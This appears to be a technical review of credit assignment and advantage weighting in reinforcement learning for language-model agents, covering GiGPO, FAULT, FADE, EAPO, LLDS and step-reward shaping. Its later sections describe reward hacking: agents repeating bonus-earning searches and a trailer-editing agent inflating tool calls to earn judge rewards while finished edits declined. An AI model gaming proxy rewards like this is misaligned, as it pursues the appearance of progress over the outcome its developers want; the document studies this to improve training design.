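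In GiGPO, discounting has a different effect, because the method normalises again at each state. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95, two agents leave the same state 50 steps before the end of their attempts, and one succeeds. Normalisation turns their discounted outcomes of 0.08 and 0 into +1 and −1, so the early step gets as much credit as a late one. Normalisation also magnifies small differences in speed. If both agents succeed, one after ten more steps and the other after eleven, their discounted outcomes of 0.60 and 0.57 also become +1 and −1. This gives GiGPO a learning signal when every attempt succeeds, but it can penalise one extra step as much as a failure.

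### Letting the model diagnose its own failures

When every attempt in a group fails, group comparisons based on outcomes can't distinguish between them. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the agent read its finished attempt, together with the outcome, and list its errors. For each error, the agent gives the type and the step where it occurred, and quotes that step exactly. A program discards any entry whose quotation doesn't match the step. This catches invented evidence, but the agent can still misdiagnose a step it quotes correctly.

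Zhu and colleagues first train the model on diagnoses by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and then have it diagnose itself. To set the penalty for each type of error, they compare attempts at the same task and estimate how strongly each type is associated with failure. The type with the strongest association gets a penalty of 1, and the other penalties are set relative to it. The penalties reflect only association, so an error type can be penalized without causing failure. For example, a lost agent may repeat itself and also fail, even if the repetition didn't cause the failure.

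An attempt with $T_i$ steps and $n_{i,k}$ errors of type $k$ gets a total penalty $P_i$, which FAULT divides among the steps:

$$P_i = \kappa\;\mathrm{clip}\left(\sum_k w_k \frac{n_{i,k}}{T_i},\; 0,\; 1\right), \qquad p_{i,t} = P_i\,\frac{h_{i,t}}{\sum_r h_{i,r}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of error type $k$, $h_{i,t}$ is the sum of the weights of the errors at step $t$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a ten-step attempt has an error of weight 0.4 at step 3 and one of weight 1 at step 7. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4/10 = 0.02 at step 3 and 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05 at step 7, for a total of 0.07. Dividing by the number of steps keeps the agent from lowering its penalty merely by making shorter attempts. A cap keeps the total penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure.

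FAULT subtracts these penalties from the outcome and then makes GiGPO's two comparisons, one across the whole group and one at shared states. It subtracts means but does not divide by standard deviations, so small penalties stay small even when every attempt in the group fails, which avoids the amplification that ruined Wang's agents. As a side effect, every step without a diagnosed error in such a group gets a slightly positive advantage in the group-wide comparison, including steps whose errors the model missed.

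On ALFWorld, FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. GiGPO's 31-point gain over GRPO came from groups in which every attempt succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties fall on the right steps. A language model judge, which did not see the penalties, marked the decisive error in each failed attempt. They ranked each attempt's steps by penalty and scored 1 if the decisive error came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. FAULT averaged 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. This score does not measure how many steps lie between the penalty and the error, and it depends on the judge being right. It may also favour FAULT, because FAULT's diagnoses, like the judge's, come from a language model reading transcripts.

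GiGPO barely beat chance at finding the decisive error, yet it trained much better agents than GRPO in the same study. With a four-billion-parameter model, GiGPO reached 73.9% success on ALFWorld and GRPO reached 49.3%. A method evidently doesn't have to locate the worst mistake in each attempt to be useful, perhaps because its errors partly average out over many attempts.

FAULT reached 91.0% on ALFWorld with that model. Part of the gain came from the initial training on diagnoses, which by itself raised GiGPO to 80.6% and GRPO to 71.6%. FAULT did worse than both on search questions, where attempts are much shorter. It averaged 43.8%, while GRPO and GiGPO with the same initial training averaged 45.7% and 46.5%.

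## What happens when positive and negative advantages differ in size?

Developers have to choose how strongly training raises the probability of good attempts and lowers that of bad ones, as well as which steps deserve credit. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the advantages in a group sum to zero. Weighting failures more heavily, moving the baseline or adding a reward after normalisation can make the sum positive or negative. A nonzero sum affects how varied the model's responses are and whether training stays stable.

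### Two opposing pushes

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta, split the average update for one task into two parts, one making successful attempts more likely and the other making failed attempts less likely:

$$g = m_S\,\nabla_S - m_F\,\nabla_F, \qquad m_S = w_S\,p, \qquad m_F = w_F\,q$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and $q = 1-p$. A success has advantage $w_S$ and a failure has advantage $-w_F$. The vectors $\nabla_S$ and $\nabla_F$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over successful and failed attempts. In the paper, $m_S$ and $m_F$ are called positive and negative gradient mass.

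Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so without division by the standard deviation each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The successes add up to +1.5 and the failures to −1.5. To study what happens without this balance, Decugis and colleagues built AsymGRPO, which divides negative advantages by a constant $\delta$ and leaves positive ones alone:

| $\delta$ | Each success | Each failure | Net advantage |
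|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.5 |
| 1 (Dr. GRPO) | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.125 | +0.75 |

As $\delta$ grows, the failures drop out and the model simply imitates its own successes.

Training only on successes gives the same gradient, on average, as training only on failures if their advantages are equal in size. The earlier search agent writes good and poor queries equally often, and it succeeds after 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. The gradient of a query's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of a good query is +0.5 for a good query and −0.5 for a poor one. If training uses only successes, with an advantage of 1, good queries contribute 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2 and poor ones −0.05. If it uses only failures, with an advantage of −1, good queries contribute −0.05 and poor ones +0.2. The total is +0.15 in both cases.

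In the group of eight, doubling the negative advantages is the same as multiplying the balanced advantages by 1.25 and then subtracting 0.1875 from all eight. The subtracted constant acts as a baseline and cancels on average, so the average update for any one task keeps its direction. Decugis and colleagues conclude that the large effects they saw on entropy must come from the optimiser. The multiplier is $1+p$ when $\delta = 0.5$, so easy tasks gain a little weight relative to hard ones, and AsymGRPO doesn't isolate the balance quite as cleanly as they intended.

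### How a net advantage reaches tokens the model never wrote

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising a token's log-probability increases its logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A large step that raises the first token's log-probability changes the logits by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and the probabilities become about 79%, 14% and 8%. A step of the same size in the opposite direction gives about 59%, 28% and 13%. The upward step concentrates probability on a token that was already likely, whereas the downward step shifts probability to the other tokens without targeting a particular one.

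However, pushing a token down spreads probability only if the token was likely. The same step down on the 10% token leaves about 83%, 14% and 2%, more concentrated than before. If every sampled token got the same negative advantage, many small pushes on likely tokens would spread the distribution, and a few large pushes on unlikely tokens would concentrate it. To a first approximation these effects cancel, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

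Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, upsets this cancellation for rare tokens. A token $j$ that appears nowhere in the batch still gets a small push from every token that does, and these pushes add up to

$$-\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\,\pi(j)$$

Balanced advantages sum to zero. If the advantages instead sum to −1.5, a token that is missing from the batch and has a probability of one in a million gets an upward push of 0.0000015. Plain gradient descent would barely move it. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a tiny gradient that keeps the same sign moves a weight about as far as a large one. Under Adam, all the tokens missing from the batch therefore rise by roughly the same amount, however improbable they are.

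When the net advantage is negative, rare tokens can together gain a meaningful amount of probability. If they share 1% of the probability and each of their logits rises by 1, their share becomes about 2.7%. A positive net advantage lowers their share instead.

Decugis and colleagues prove this for a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient and has no memory. They also assume that the rare tokens' probabilities are unrelated to the context. Simulations with Adam's usual memory behaved the same way for tokens sampled rarely enough. The argument predicts whether entropy rises or falls, but not by how much.

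The trained weights fit the prediction. In runs that favoured failures, the main component of the change in the model's output layer moved at least 99.9% of the vocabulary in the same direction, including Thai and Arabic text that has no use in programming. In a seven-billion-parameter model trained with $\delta = 0.3$, the output layer accounted for about 97% of the total weight change, compared with less than 10% under Dr. GRPO. Much of that training produced a shift that was nearly the same for every problem.

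### The experiments at Meta

Experiments on this balance trained two models on competitive programming problems, each answered in a single response. One model had seven billion parameters and had first been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The other, CWM, had 32 billion. Scaling down the advantages of failed attempts made entropy collapse, and scaling them up made it rise. Entropy tracked the size of a single success's advantage relative to a single failure's. Under balanced training, this ratio is $q/p$, the failure rate divided by the success rate, or 2.33 when 30% of attempts succeed.

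Higher entropy did not bring more varied solutions. Across the methods, models with higher entropy tended to have less diverse output. The table gives results for the smaller model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming problems:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial solutions | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% |
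| AsymGRPO, $\delta = 0.5$ | 35.7% | 60.5% |
| Power, $\alpha = 2$ | 40.3% | 66.0% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% |

Doubling the weight of failures made both results slightly worse than Dr. GRPO's, though the difference in the first column is within the reported error of about two points. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, which were not used in the reinforcement learning, the same model scored 43.1% against 37.9% for Dr. GRPO's, but with errors of around five points.

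Decugis and colleagues advise starting with balanced advantages and favouring failures only if entropy collapses. They explain that successful attempts resemble one another, so reinforcing them keeps pushing the model in the same few directions. By one measure of the model's internal representations, successful attempts were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated as failed ones. Failures are more spread out and, on this explanation, counteract the narrowing. The smaller model's runs used a $\delta$ of 0.3 or 0.5, while the larger model's used 0.8.

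FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) automates the advice. It multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantage by $(1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, and divides negative advantages by $\delta$. Two running averages set the constants:

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}, \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(1 + \hat H - H^*,\; 0.3,\; 1\big)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the recent success rate, $\hat H$ is the recent entropy and $H^*$ is a target entropy. The constant $\alpha$ gives most weight to tasks whose success rate is close to the current average, and $\delta$ leaves the advantages balanced until entropy falls below the target. If the average success rate is 25% and entropy is 0.5 below the target, then $\alpha = 3$ and $\delta = 0.5$, and the group with two successes gets advantages of about +0.42 and −0.28.

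Most of FADE's improvement seems to come from weighting by difficulty. The Power method in the table uses only that weighting, with a fixed $\alpha$ and balanced advantages, and comes within half a point of FADE on single attempts. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Power scored slightly higher than FADE with the smaller model. But removing $\delta$ from FADE caused entropy to collapse, so the correction probably helps keep long runs stable.

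These experiments don't show how the balance affects agents. Decugis and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter software-engineering agent that could take up to 128 steps per attempt, but every method they compared on it had balanced advantages.

### Learning mainly from failures

Other researchers recommend weighting failures much more heavily. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on successes and others only on failures, using tasks with checkable answers. According to the summary in *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), training only on successes improved models' first attempts but reduced the number of problems they could solve given many attempts. Training only on failures preserved exploration and did better when models had many attempts.

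Zhu, Xia and colleagues also proposed a mixture called Weighted-REINFORCE. *AGPO* (2026) defines it as giving a right answer an advantage of $+\lambda$ and a wrong one −1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the group of eight has a net advantage of 0.2 − 6 = −5.8. The sum is positive only if more than 91% of attempts succeed, so the same $\lambda$ can spread probability on hard tasks and concentrate it on easy ones.

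Zeng and colleagues, at Baidu, tested the same idea on medical questions with no single right answer. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with four responses per question and counted a response as positive if its reward was at least the mean of the four. The reward combined correct formatting, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning and a judge model's rating of the reasoning. Training only on positive responses quickly reduced entropy and made the model's responses shorter, while training only on negative ones kept entropy high and made its responses longer.

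On one dataset, CMD, whether the positive or negative half of the data looks more valuable depends on the measure. The positive-only model had a higher judge score than the negative-only model (0.783 against 0.544), but less word overlap with the references (0.147 against 0.194).

Zeng and colleagues then varied one weight from 0.05 to 5 while holding the other at 1, and concluded that failures should count about five times as much as successes. On the urology dataset RJUA, success and failure weights of 1 and 5 gave a word-overlap score of 0.335, and weights of 0.2 and 1 gave 0.337, compared with 0.301 for equal weights. They treat the similarity of the first two scores as confirmation, because both settings have the same ratio. But weights of 5 and 1 gave 0.302 and weights of 1 and 0.2 gave 0.274, although these settings also share a ratio. That gap of 0.028 is nearly as large as the gain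 from the recommended ratio. On CMD, no ratio was clearly best.

Their method, EAPO, keeps the weight on negative responses at 1 and ties the weight on positive ones to entropy:

$$w^+ = \mathrm{clip}\left(0.2 \times \frac{H_t}{H_0},\; 0,\; 2\right)$$

where $H_t$ is the current entropy and $H_0$ the initial one. If entropy halves, the weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This resembles FADE's rule, but EAPO favours failures from the start, while FADE waits for entropy to fall. EAPO kept entropy steady where fixed weights let it collapse or explode. Its average score was 0.664, compared with 0.662 for negative responses alone and 0.655 for GRPO, so the benefit is mainly steadier training.

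### Failures from an older policy

To save time, many training systems generate responses with one copy of the model while training another. The responses then come from a slightly older policy, and the effect of adding a constant to every advantage no longer averages to zero. Suppose the old policy wrote good and poor queries equally often, but the current one writes good queries 90% of the time. The gradient of the current log-probability is +0.1 for a good query and −0.9 for a poor one, which averages to −0.4 over the old samples instead of zero. Adding 0.1 to every advantage would therefore move the model back towards the old mixture, and subtracting 0.1 would move it further away.

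AsymRE (Arnal and colleagues, 2025) uses this pull deliberately by lowering the baseline below the group mean. With a baseline of 0.15 instead of 0.25, successes in the group of eight get an advantage of +0.85 and failures get −0.15, for a net advantage of +0.8. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that the extra term amounts to imitating the older policy's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds the intuition that failures from a different policy are not especially worth learning from, since the current model may no longer make those mistakes. Decugis and colleagues list AsymRE as a method that favours failures, which appears to be an error.

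In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks after training on older responses, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 (79.2% versus 70.2%) but lower on the 2025 AIME problems (14.2% versus 18.5%).

Old failures do the most damage when the training code doesn't compare the current policy with the old one. PPO clips the probability ratio between the two, as does GRPO, and this stops the push on a failed token once its probability has fallen by a fifth. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao et al., 2026) studies a simpler loss without this ratio, so the system doesn't have to store old probabilities. Under that loss, a failed token is pushed down harder as it becomes less likely, because the gradient for its logit grows with one minus its probability. This factor rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as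 the token's probability falls from 90% to 10%.

The diagnosis uses the average negative log-probability per token, which measures how unlikely the current model finds a response. Suppose it is 0.5 for the two successes in the group of eight and 2 for the six old failures. When each value is multiplied by the size of its advantage, the successes contribute 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the loss and the failures contribute 6 × 0.25 × 2 = 3. The failures therefore contribute four times as much, even though the advantages sum to zero.

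ASymPO divides each response's loss by that response's own average, so successes and failures each contribute 1.5 to the loss. In effect, this raises a success's advantage from +0.75 to +1.5 and shrinks a failure's from −0.25 to −0.125. The net advantage rises from zero to +2.25. SPO, a cruder alternative in the same paper, multiplies every negative advantage by 0.2.

The uncorrected loss collapsed on all three models tested, which had between 1.7 and four billion parameters and learned mathematics. Both corrections prevented the collapse:

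| Model | GRPO with old probabilities | SPO | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 37.5% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, three billion | 30.8% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3, four billion | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.1% |

These are average accuracies over six benchmarks. The corrections roughly match GRPO, so their advantage is a simpler training system.

### Why the recommendations differ

The recommended weights on failures, relative to balanced training, range from one fifth to five:

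| Study | Task | Model size | Weight on failures | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decugis and colleagues | Programming | 7 and 32 billion | 1, or up to 3.3 if entropy collapses | Up to 30 updates old, with clipping |
| Zeng and colleagues | Open-ended medical questions | 8 billion | About 5 | Ordinary GRPO sampling, with clipping |
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics | 1.7 to 4 billion | 0.2 | From an older policy, without clipping |

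Clipping is probably the most important difference. The Meta runs also used old responses, but clipping stopped them from indefinitely lowering the probability of a token from a failed response. If nothing else limits that decrease, negative advantages need a smaller weight.

"Failure" also means different things in different tasks. A wrong program fails its tests, but an answer to a medical question can count as a failure just for being worse than the average of four responses. When many different answers are acceptable, training the model to imitate the above-average ones may make its answers less varied for little benefit, which would be a reason to weight negative advantages more heavily.

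Model size and training length could matter too. At Meta, the smaller model needed more weight on failures than the larger one, but the smallest models in the table needed less. Decugis and colleagues predict that early gains from favouring failures fade in long runs, so a short experiment could make a large weight on failures look better than it is. These explanations remain inferences because no study in the table varied data age, task and model size together.

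Noise is another reason to give failures a smaller weight. If failures produce noisier gradients than successes, the least noisy update scales them down. Failures that are 1.4 times as long, with 1.35 times as much squared gradient per token, have about 1.9 times the total squared gradient. By the calculation of Decugis and colleagues, the best $\delta$ for reducing noise would then also be about 1.9, which nearly halves the negative advantages. But ignoring the difference adds little noise. Even if failures had twice the squared gradient of successes, balanced advantages would raise the average squared size of the gradient estimate by at most 12.5%.

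### When the right answers become less likely

Negative advantages can lower the probability of correct attempts even when a group's net advantage is zero. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied this in search agents trained with the Search-R1 software. They define lazy likelihood displacement, mentioned earlier, as a correct response's probability stagnating or falling even though its advantage is positive.

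According to their theorem, displacement gets worse when the failed responses are improbable and when the model represents them internally in much the same way as correct ones. Suppose a correct and a failed attempt contain the same word in similar contexts, with advantages of +1 and −1. The word has a probability of 90% in the correct attempt and 30% in the failed one. Each attempt pushes the word's logit in its own context with a strength of one minus that probability, which gives 0.1 and 0.7. If the two contexts have a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, the word's logit in the correct context changes in proportion to 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.46, so training makes the right word less likely.

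In this example, the effect disappears if either condition is missing. With a similarity of 0.1, the change is 0.1 − 0.07 = +0.03. If the word is as probable in the failed attempt as in the correct one, the change is 0.1 − 0.08 = +0.02.

Search agents often meet both conditions. In one pair of attempts, the agents were asked who won the 2015 final of Australia's National Rugby League. Both searched for almost the same words and got the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned a reward of 1, while the other answered "North Queensland" and earned 0. GRPO then rewarded a search in the first attempt and penalised the same search in the second. Retrieved passages add to the problem because the model didn't write them, and it assigns lower probabilities to its own text after reading them. The more searches an attempt contained, the less probable the model's own text became.

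Deng and colleagues counted the first search of a failed attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt's search. As the agent learned to search, the share of failed attempts with a correct first search rose from a low level to about 60% by update 140, so more failures began with behaviour the agent should have kept. The probability of the first response fell faster than the second's and dropped below it around update 110.

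The probability of correct responses changed in three phases. At first, it stayed flat while the reward rose. Between updates 60 and 120, it fell slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed normal in size. After update 120, it fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. The less probable a response becomes, the more strongly training lowers its probability, so the decline accelerates. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement for most of this time.

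To check that GRPO's updates were responsible, Deng and colleagues saved a three-billion-parameter model at several points in training. They applied a single update for each question, restoring the saved weights every time. Between updates 120 and 140 of training, these single updates made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, but response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so longer responses were not the cause.

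Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when training makes a response less likely that it should preserve. For each token $k$ of an action, let $\Delta_k$ be the old log-probability minus the new one, so that a positive value means a fall. The penalty for an action is

$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\;\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

which LLDS averages over all tokens and adds to the GRPO loss with a weight of 0.2 in most runs. Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The action as a whole has become less likely, so the penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the second token had risen by 0.5 instead, the whole action would have become more likely and the penalty would be zero. LLDS protects every response whose advantage is zero or higher, which includes the failed attempts in an all-fail group.

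Without the penalty, all four models collapsed within 300 updates. With a weight of 0.01, a three-billion-parameter model collapsed about 20 updates later than without it, and with a weight of 0.2 it trained past 500 updates without collapsing. Exact match over seven question-answering datasets improved for every model:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Three billion, base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
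| Three billion, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Seven billion, base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Seven billion, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 48.3% |

A variant that protects the final answer less, to encourage more searching, raised the first model to 44.0%, a relative gain of 41% over GRPO, not the 45.2% stated in the paper's abstract.

The GRPO figures come from Jin and colleagues' best checkpoints before collapse, so much of the gain may come from being able to train for longer. PPO, which did not collapse in this setting, reached 43.1% with the seven-billion-parameter base model, so LLDS's lead over a stable method was about five points. The results are good evidence that preventing the fall in probability prevents the collapse, but they don't rule out that a stronger general penalty on changes to the policy would work as well.

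### What shaping does to the balance

Shaping bonuses and penalties can also unbalance positive and negative advantages, and the effect depends on whether the code adds them before or after subtracting the group mean. The experiments above used whole-response rewards and did not test shaping directly, so its consequences here are inferred from arithmetic.

Adding a bonus before subtracting the mean reward can change which attempts have positive advantages, although the advantages still sum to zero. Suppose three of the six failures in the group of eight earn 0.5 for finding a useful passage. The mean reward rises to 0.4375, so the successes get +0.5625, the failures with the bonus +0.0625 and the other failures −0.4375. Part of the upward push now goes to failed attempts, as it did in the four-attempt group with a large bonus. If the method also doubles negative advantages, it doubles them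 only for the three failures without the bonus.

If the code adds a bonus after the subtraction, the advantages no longer add up to zero. Giving the same three failures an extra 0.2 creates a net advantage of +0.6, and a penalty of 0.2 creates −0.6. By the argument about Adam, repeated bonuses should lower the probability of rare tokens and repeated penalties should raise it. Subtracting the mean bonus first avoids this. The three failures then get +0.125 each and the other five attempts get −0.075 each, so the total is zero.

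TACA's correction for negative credit on tool tokens is a bonus of the second kind. It can only increase the total over all tokens, and in the earlier example it added 42.4. FAULT subtracts its penalties from the outcome before centring, so they don't create a net advantage across the group's attempts.

Centred advantages may still not balance when the loss sums over tokens. If the two successes have 500 tokens each and the six failures have 800 each, the token-weighted total is 2 × 500 × 0.75 − 6 × 800 × 0.25 = −450. A bonus of 0.2 per token on three 50-token queries adds only 30, so long failures can affect the balance more than the shaping does. Dividing by response length, as GRPO does, would remove this imbalance.

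A baseline that is too high or too low has the same effect as an uncentred penalty or bonus. If a critic estimates the chance of success in the group of eight at 35% instead of 25%, the two successes each get an advantage of +0.65 and the six failures each get −0.35, for a total of −0.8. Decugis and colleagues expect overestimates to inflate entropy and underestimates to make it collapse. A potential can have the same effect if the method credits each step with all later rewards and doesn't centre the result, because the potential then serves as the baseline.

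CoRPO deliberately raises its baseline, so the advantages of the four opera-house attempts with the bonus add up to −2.5. If all four attempts fail and none receives a bonus, each gets −1 and the total is −4, whereas GRPO would leave the model unchanged. Decugis and colleagues predict that CoRPO raises entropy on hard tasks, where such groups are most common.

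## What happens to actions that are rewarded directly?

An agent that earns a bonus for an action tends to keep taking that action after the action has stopped helping, because the bonus arrives every time. The reward for the outcome comes only once, is uncertain, and depends on every step of the attempt.

Suppose the search agent has read enough to answer correctly 80% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, and each further search earns 0.05 without improving its chances. Answering now has an expected return of 0.8. Searching once more before answering raises it to 0.85, and searching ten more times raises it to 1.3. The only drawback is the risk of hitting the step limit before answering, so another search increases the expected return as long as it adds less than about 6 percentage points (0.05/0.8) to that risk. The bicycle agent that rode in circles had the same kind of incentive.

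The agent also learns from the bonus sooner than from the outcome. In the earlier example, where a step raised the chance of success from 50% to 52%, it took about 625 samples for the noise to shrink to the size of the effect. With the same noise, a bonus of 0.05 takes about 100. If training credits each step only with its own reward, one sample is enough. The agent can therefore learn to search more often well before it learns whether searching helps.

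### A judge for every step of a video edit

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared outcome-only training with step rewards from a judge model. They trained the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to edit film trailers, using 797 tasks built from 49 films and their released trailers, with 81 of the tasks, from six films, kept for testing. The agent could look at frames, analyse sound and run editing software in up to 100 steps per attempt.

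| Task type | What the agent does | Steps before training |
|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the shots for one stretch of a trailer from 21 to 36 candidates | 22.3 |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | 15.3 |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 21.8 |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the video | 87.2 |

Every task has an outcome score from 0 to 1. For the first two types of task, the score is based on comparing the agent's choices with those in the real trailer. The Fine Cut score is based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgment, and the Rough Cut score combines such judgments with a comparison of timings. An attempt that delivers no valid file scores 0.

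A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the step rewards. It gave +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task. Routine file operations got 0, and errors and persistent repetition got −1. Each step's reward $r_{i,t}$ was the average of up to three such judgments. The advantage of step $t$ in attempt $i$ was

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A^{\text{outcome}}_i + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

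where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards at the same step number across the eight attempts at a task. One run kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it there until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30, following

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

so that it was already down to 0.0625 at update 25. The test scores were:

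| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Step rewards, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Step rewards, decaying weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The approximate figure follows from the overall average.)

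With a fixed weight, the step rewards beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut but did worse on the other three types. On Content Selection, the agent scored lower than before training. Its score of 0.482 was close to the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every candidate. With a decaying weight, the step rewards gave the best overall result, mostly because of a 45.4% relative gain over outcome-only training on Fine Cut. On the other three types, they averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training.

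Each row comes from a single training run. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model four times on every task, which reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The small gaps on the shorter tasks could easily be due to chance.

They also tried an even denser signal that used no rewards. They trained the model to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that was given extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the trained model scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When the copy was given suggestions for the next step, the score fell to 0.044.

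### More tool calls and fewer finished edits

The agents' behaviour on the test tasks shows what the fixed-weight rewards had taught:

| Training | Steps | Tool calls | Images seen | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Step rewards, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Step rewards, decaying weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

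The fixed-weight agent made three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, and nearly half its attempts were cut off by a limit on steps, context or output. If all the cut-off attempts had scored 0, the rest would have had to average about 0.60, far above any method's overall score. The agent had therefore presumably saved a usable file in many of the cut-off attempts and then kept working.

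The judge's rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward averaged 0.257 with a fixed weight and 0.356 with outcome-only training.

The judge's rules may explain this. Suppose that at step 40, the agent inspects another frame in four of a task's eight attempts and earns +1, while in the other four it writes its answer to a file and earns 0 for a routine file operation. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ each inspection gains 0.47 and each answer loses 0.47. On a task with a yes-or-no outcome, a step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 52% gains only about 0.04 on average from the normalised outcome. The gain from inspecting is about twelve times as large, whether or not there is anything left to find.

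The rule against repetition offered little protection because it applied only when the agent ran the exact same command three steps in a row, got the same output each time, and had clearly already finished that piece of work. An agent that looked at a slightly different frame each time would not trigger it.

The extra steps hurt most on the short tasks. On the first three task types, the fixed-weight agent used between 70 and 85 steps, compared with 32 to 38 for the outcome-only agent. On Fine Cut, the fixed-weight agent used 85, about as many as the untrained model. Fine Cut requires a lot of inspecting and adjusting anyway, which may be why taking many steps came with a higher score there.

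### Good and bad steps in one attempt

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that outcome-only training does poorly on Fine Cut because its attempts mix good and bad steps. They had the judge label every step in one set of attempts by the untrained model, and measured the mixing in each attempt as

$$\frac{2\min(n_+,\, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad steps. The measure is 0 if all the labelled steps are of one kind and 1 if the two kinds are equally common. An attempt with 10 good steps and 30 bad ones scores 20/40 = 0.5. Neutral steps don't count.

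| Task type | Good steps | Bad steps | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 55.3% | 8.7% | 0.297 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 42.7% | 12.4% | 0.355 |
| Rough Cut | 44.5% | 11.9% | 0.390 |
| Fine Cut | 16.7% | 35.8% | 0.651 |

Trajectory-level credit reinforces all the bad steps in an attempt that beats the group average, and bad steps are common on Fine Cut. The judge's rewards give good and bad steps different advantages, but at a weight of 0.5 they rarely change the sign of a step's advantage when the outcome is clear. In an attempt with an outcome advantage of +1, a step whose reward is one standard deviation below the mean still gets +0.5. Training discourages a step only if its reward is more than two standard deviations below the mean. In such attempts, the step rewards mainly change how strongly training reinforces each step.

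Mixing is a plausible reason why decaying step rewards helped most on the longest tasks, but four task types are too few to rule out other explanations. Fine Cut also has the longest attempts and the lowest starting score, so it had the most room to improve. The judge that measured the mixing also supplied the rewards. Zhao and colleagues call mixing only a possible explanation.

### Withdrawing a reward during training

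The decaying-weight run started from the fixed-weight run's model at update 20, so all differences between the two arose in the last 30 updates. Its agent kept much of the behaviour that the judge's rewards had reinforced. It looked at nearly as many images as the fixed-weight agent and wrote longer reasoning, but it usually finished the task. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, training maximises only the outcome reward, so a flawed step reward can still affect the model from which the remaining training starts, but not the training objective.

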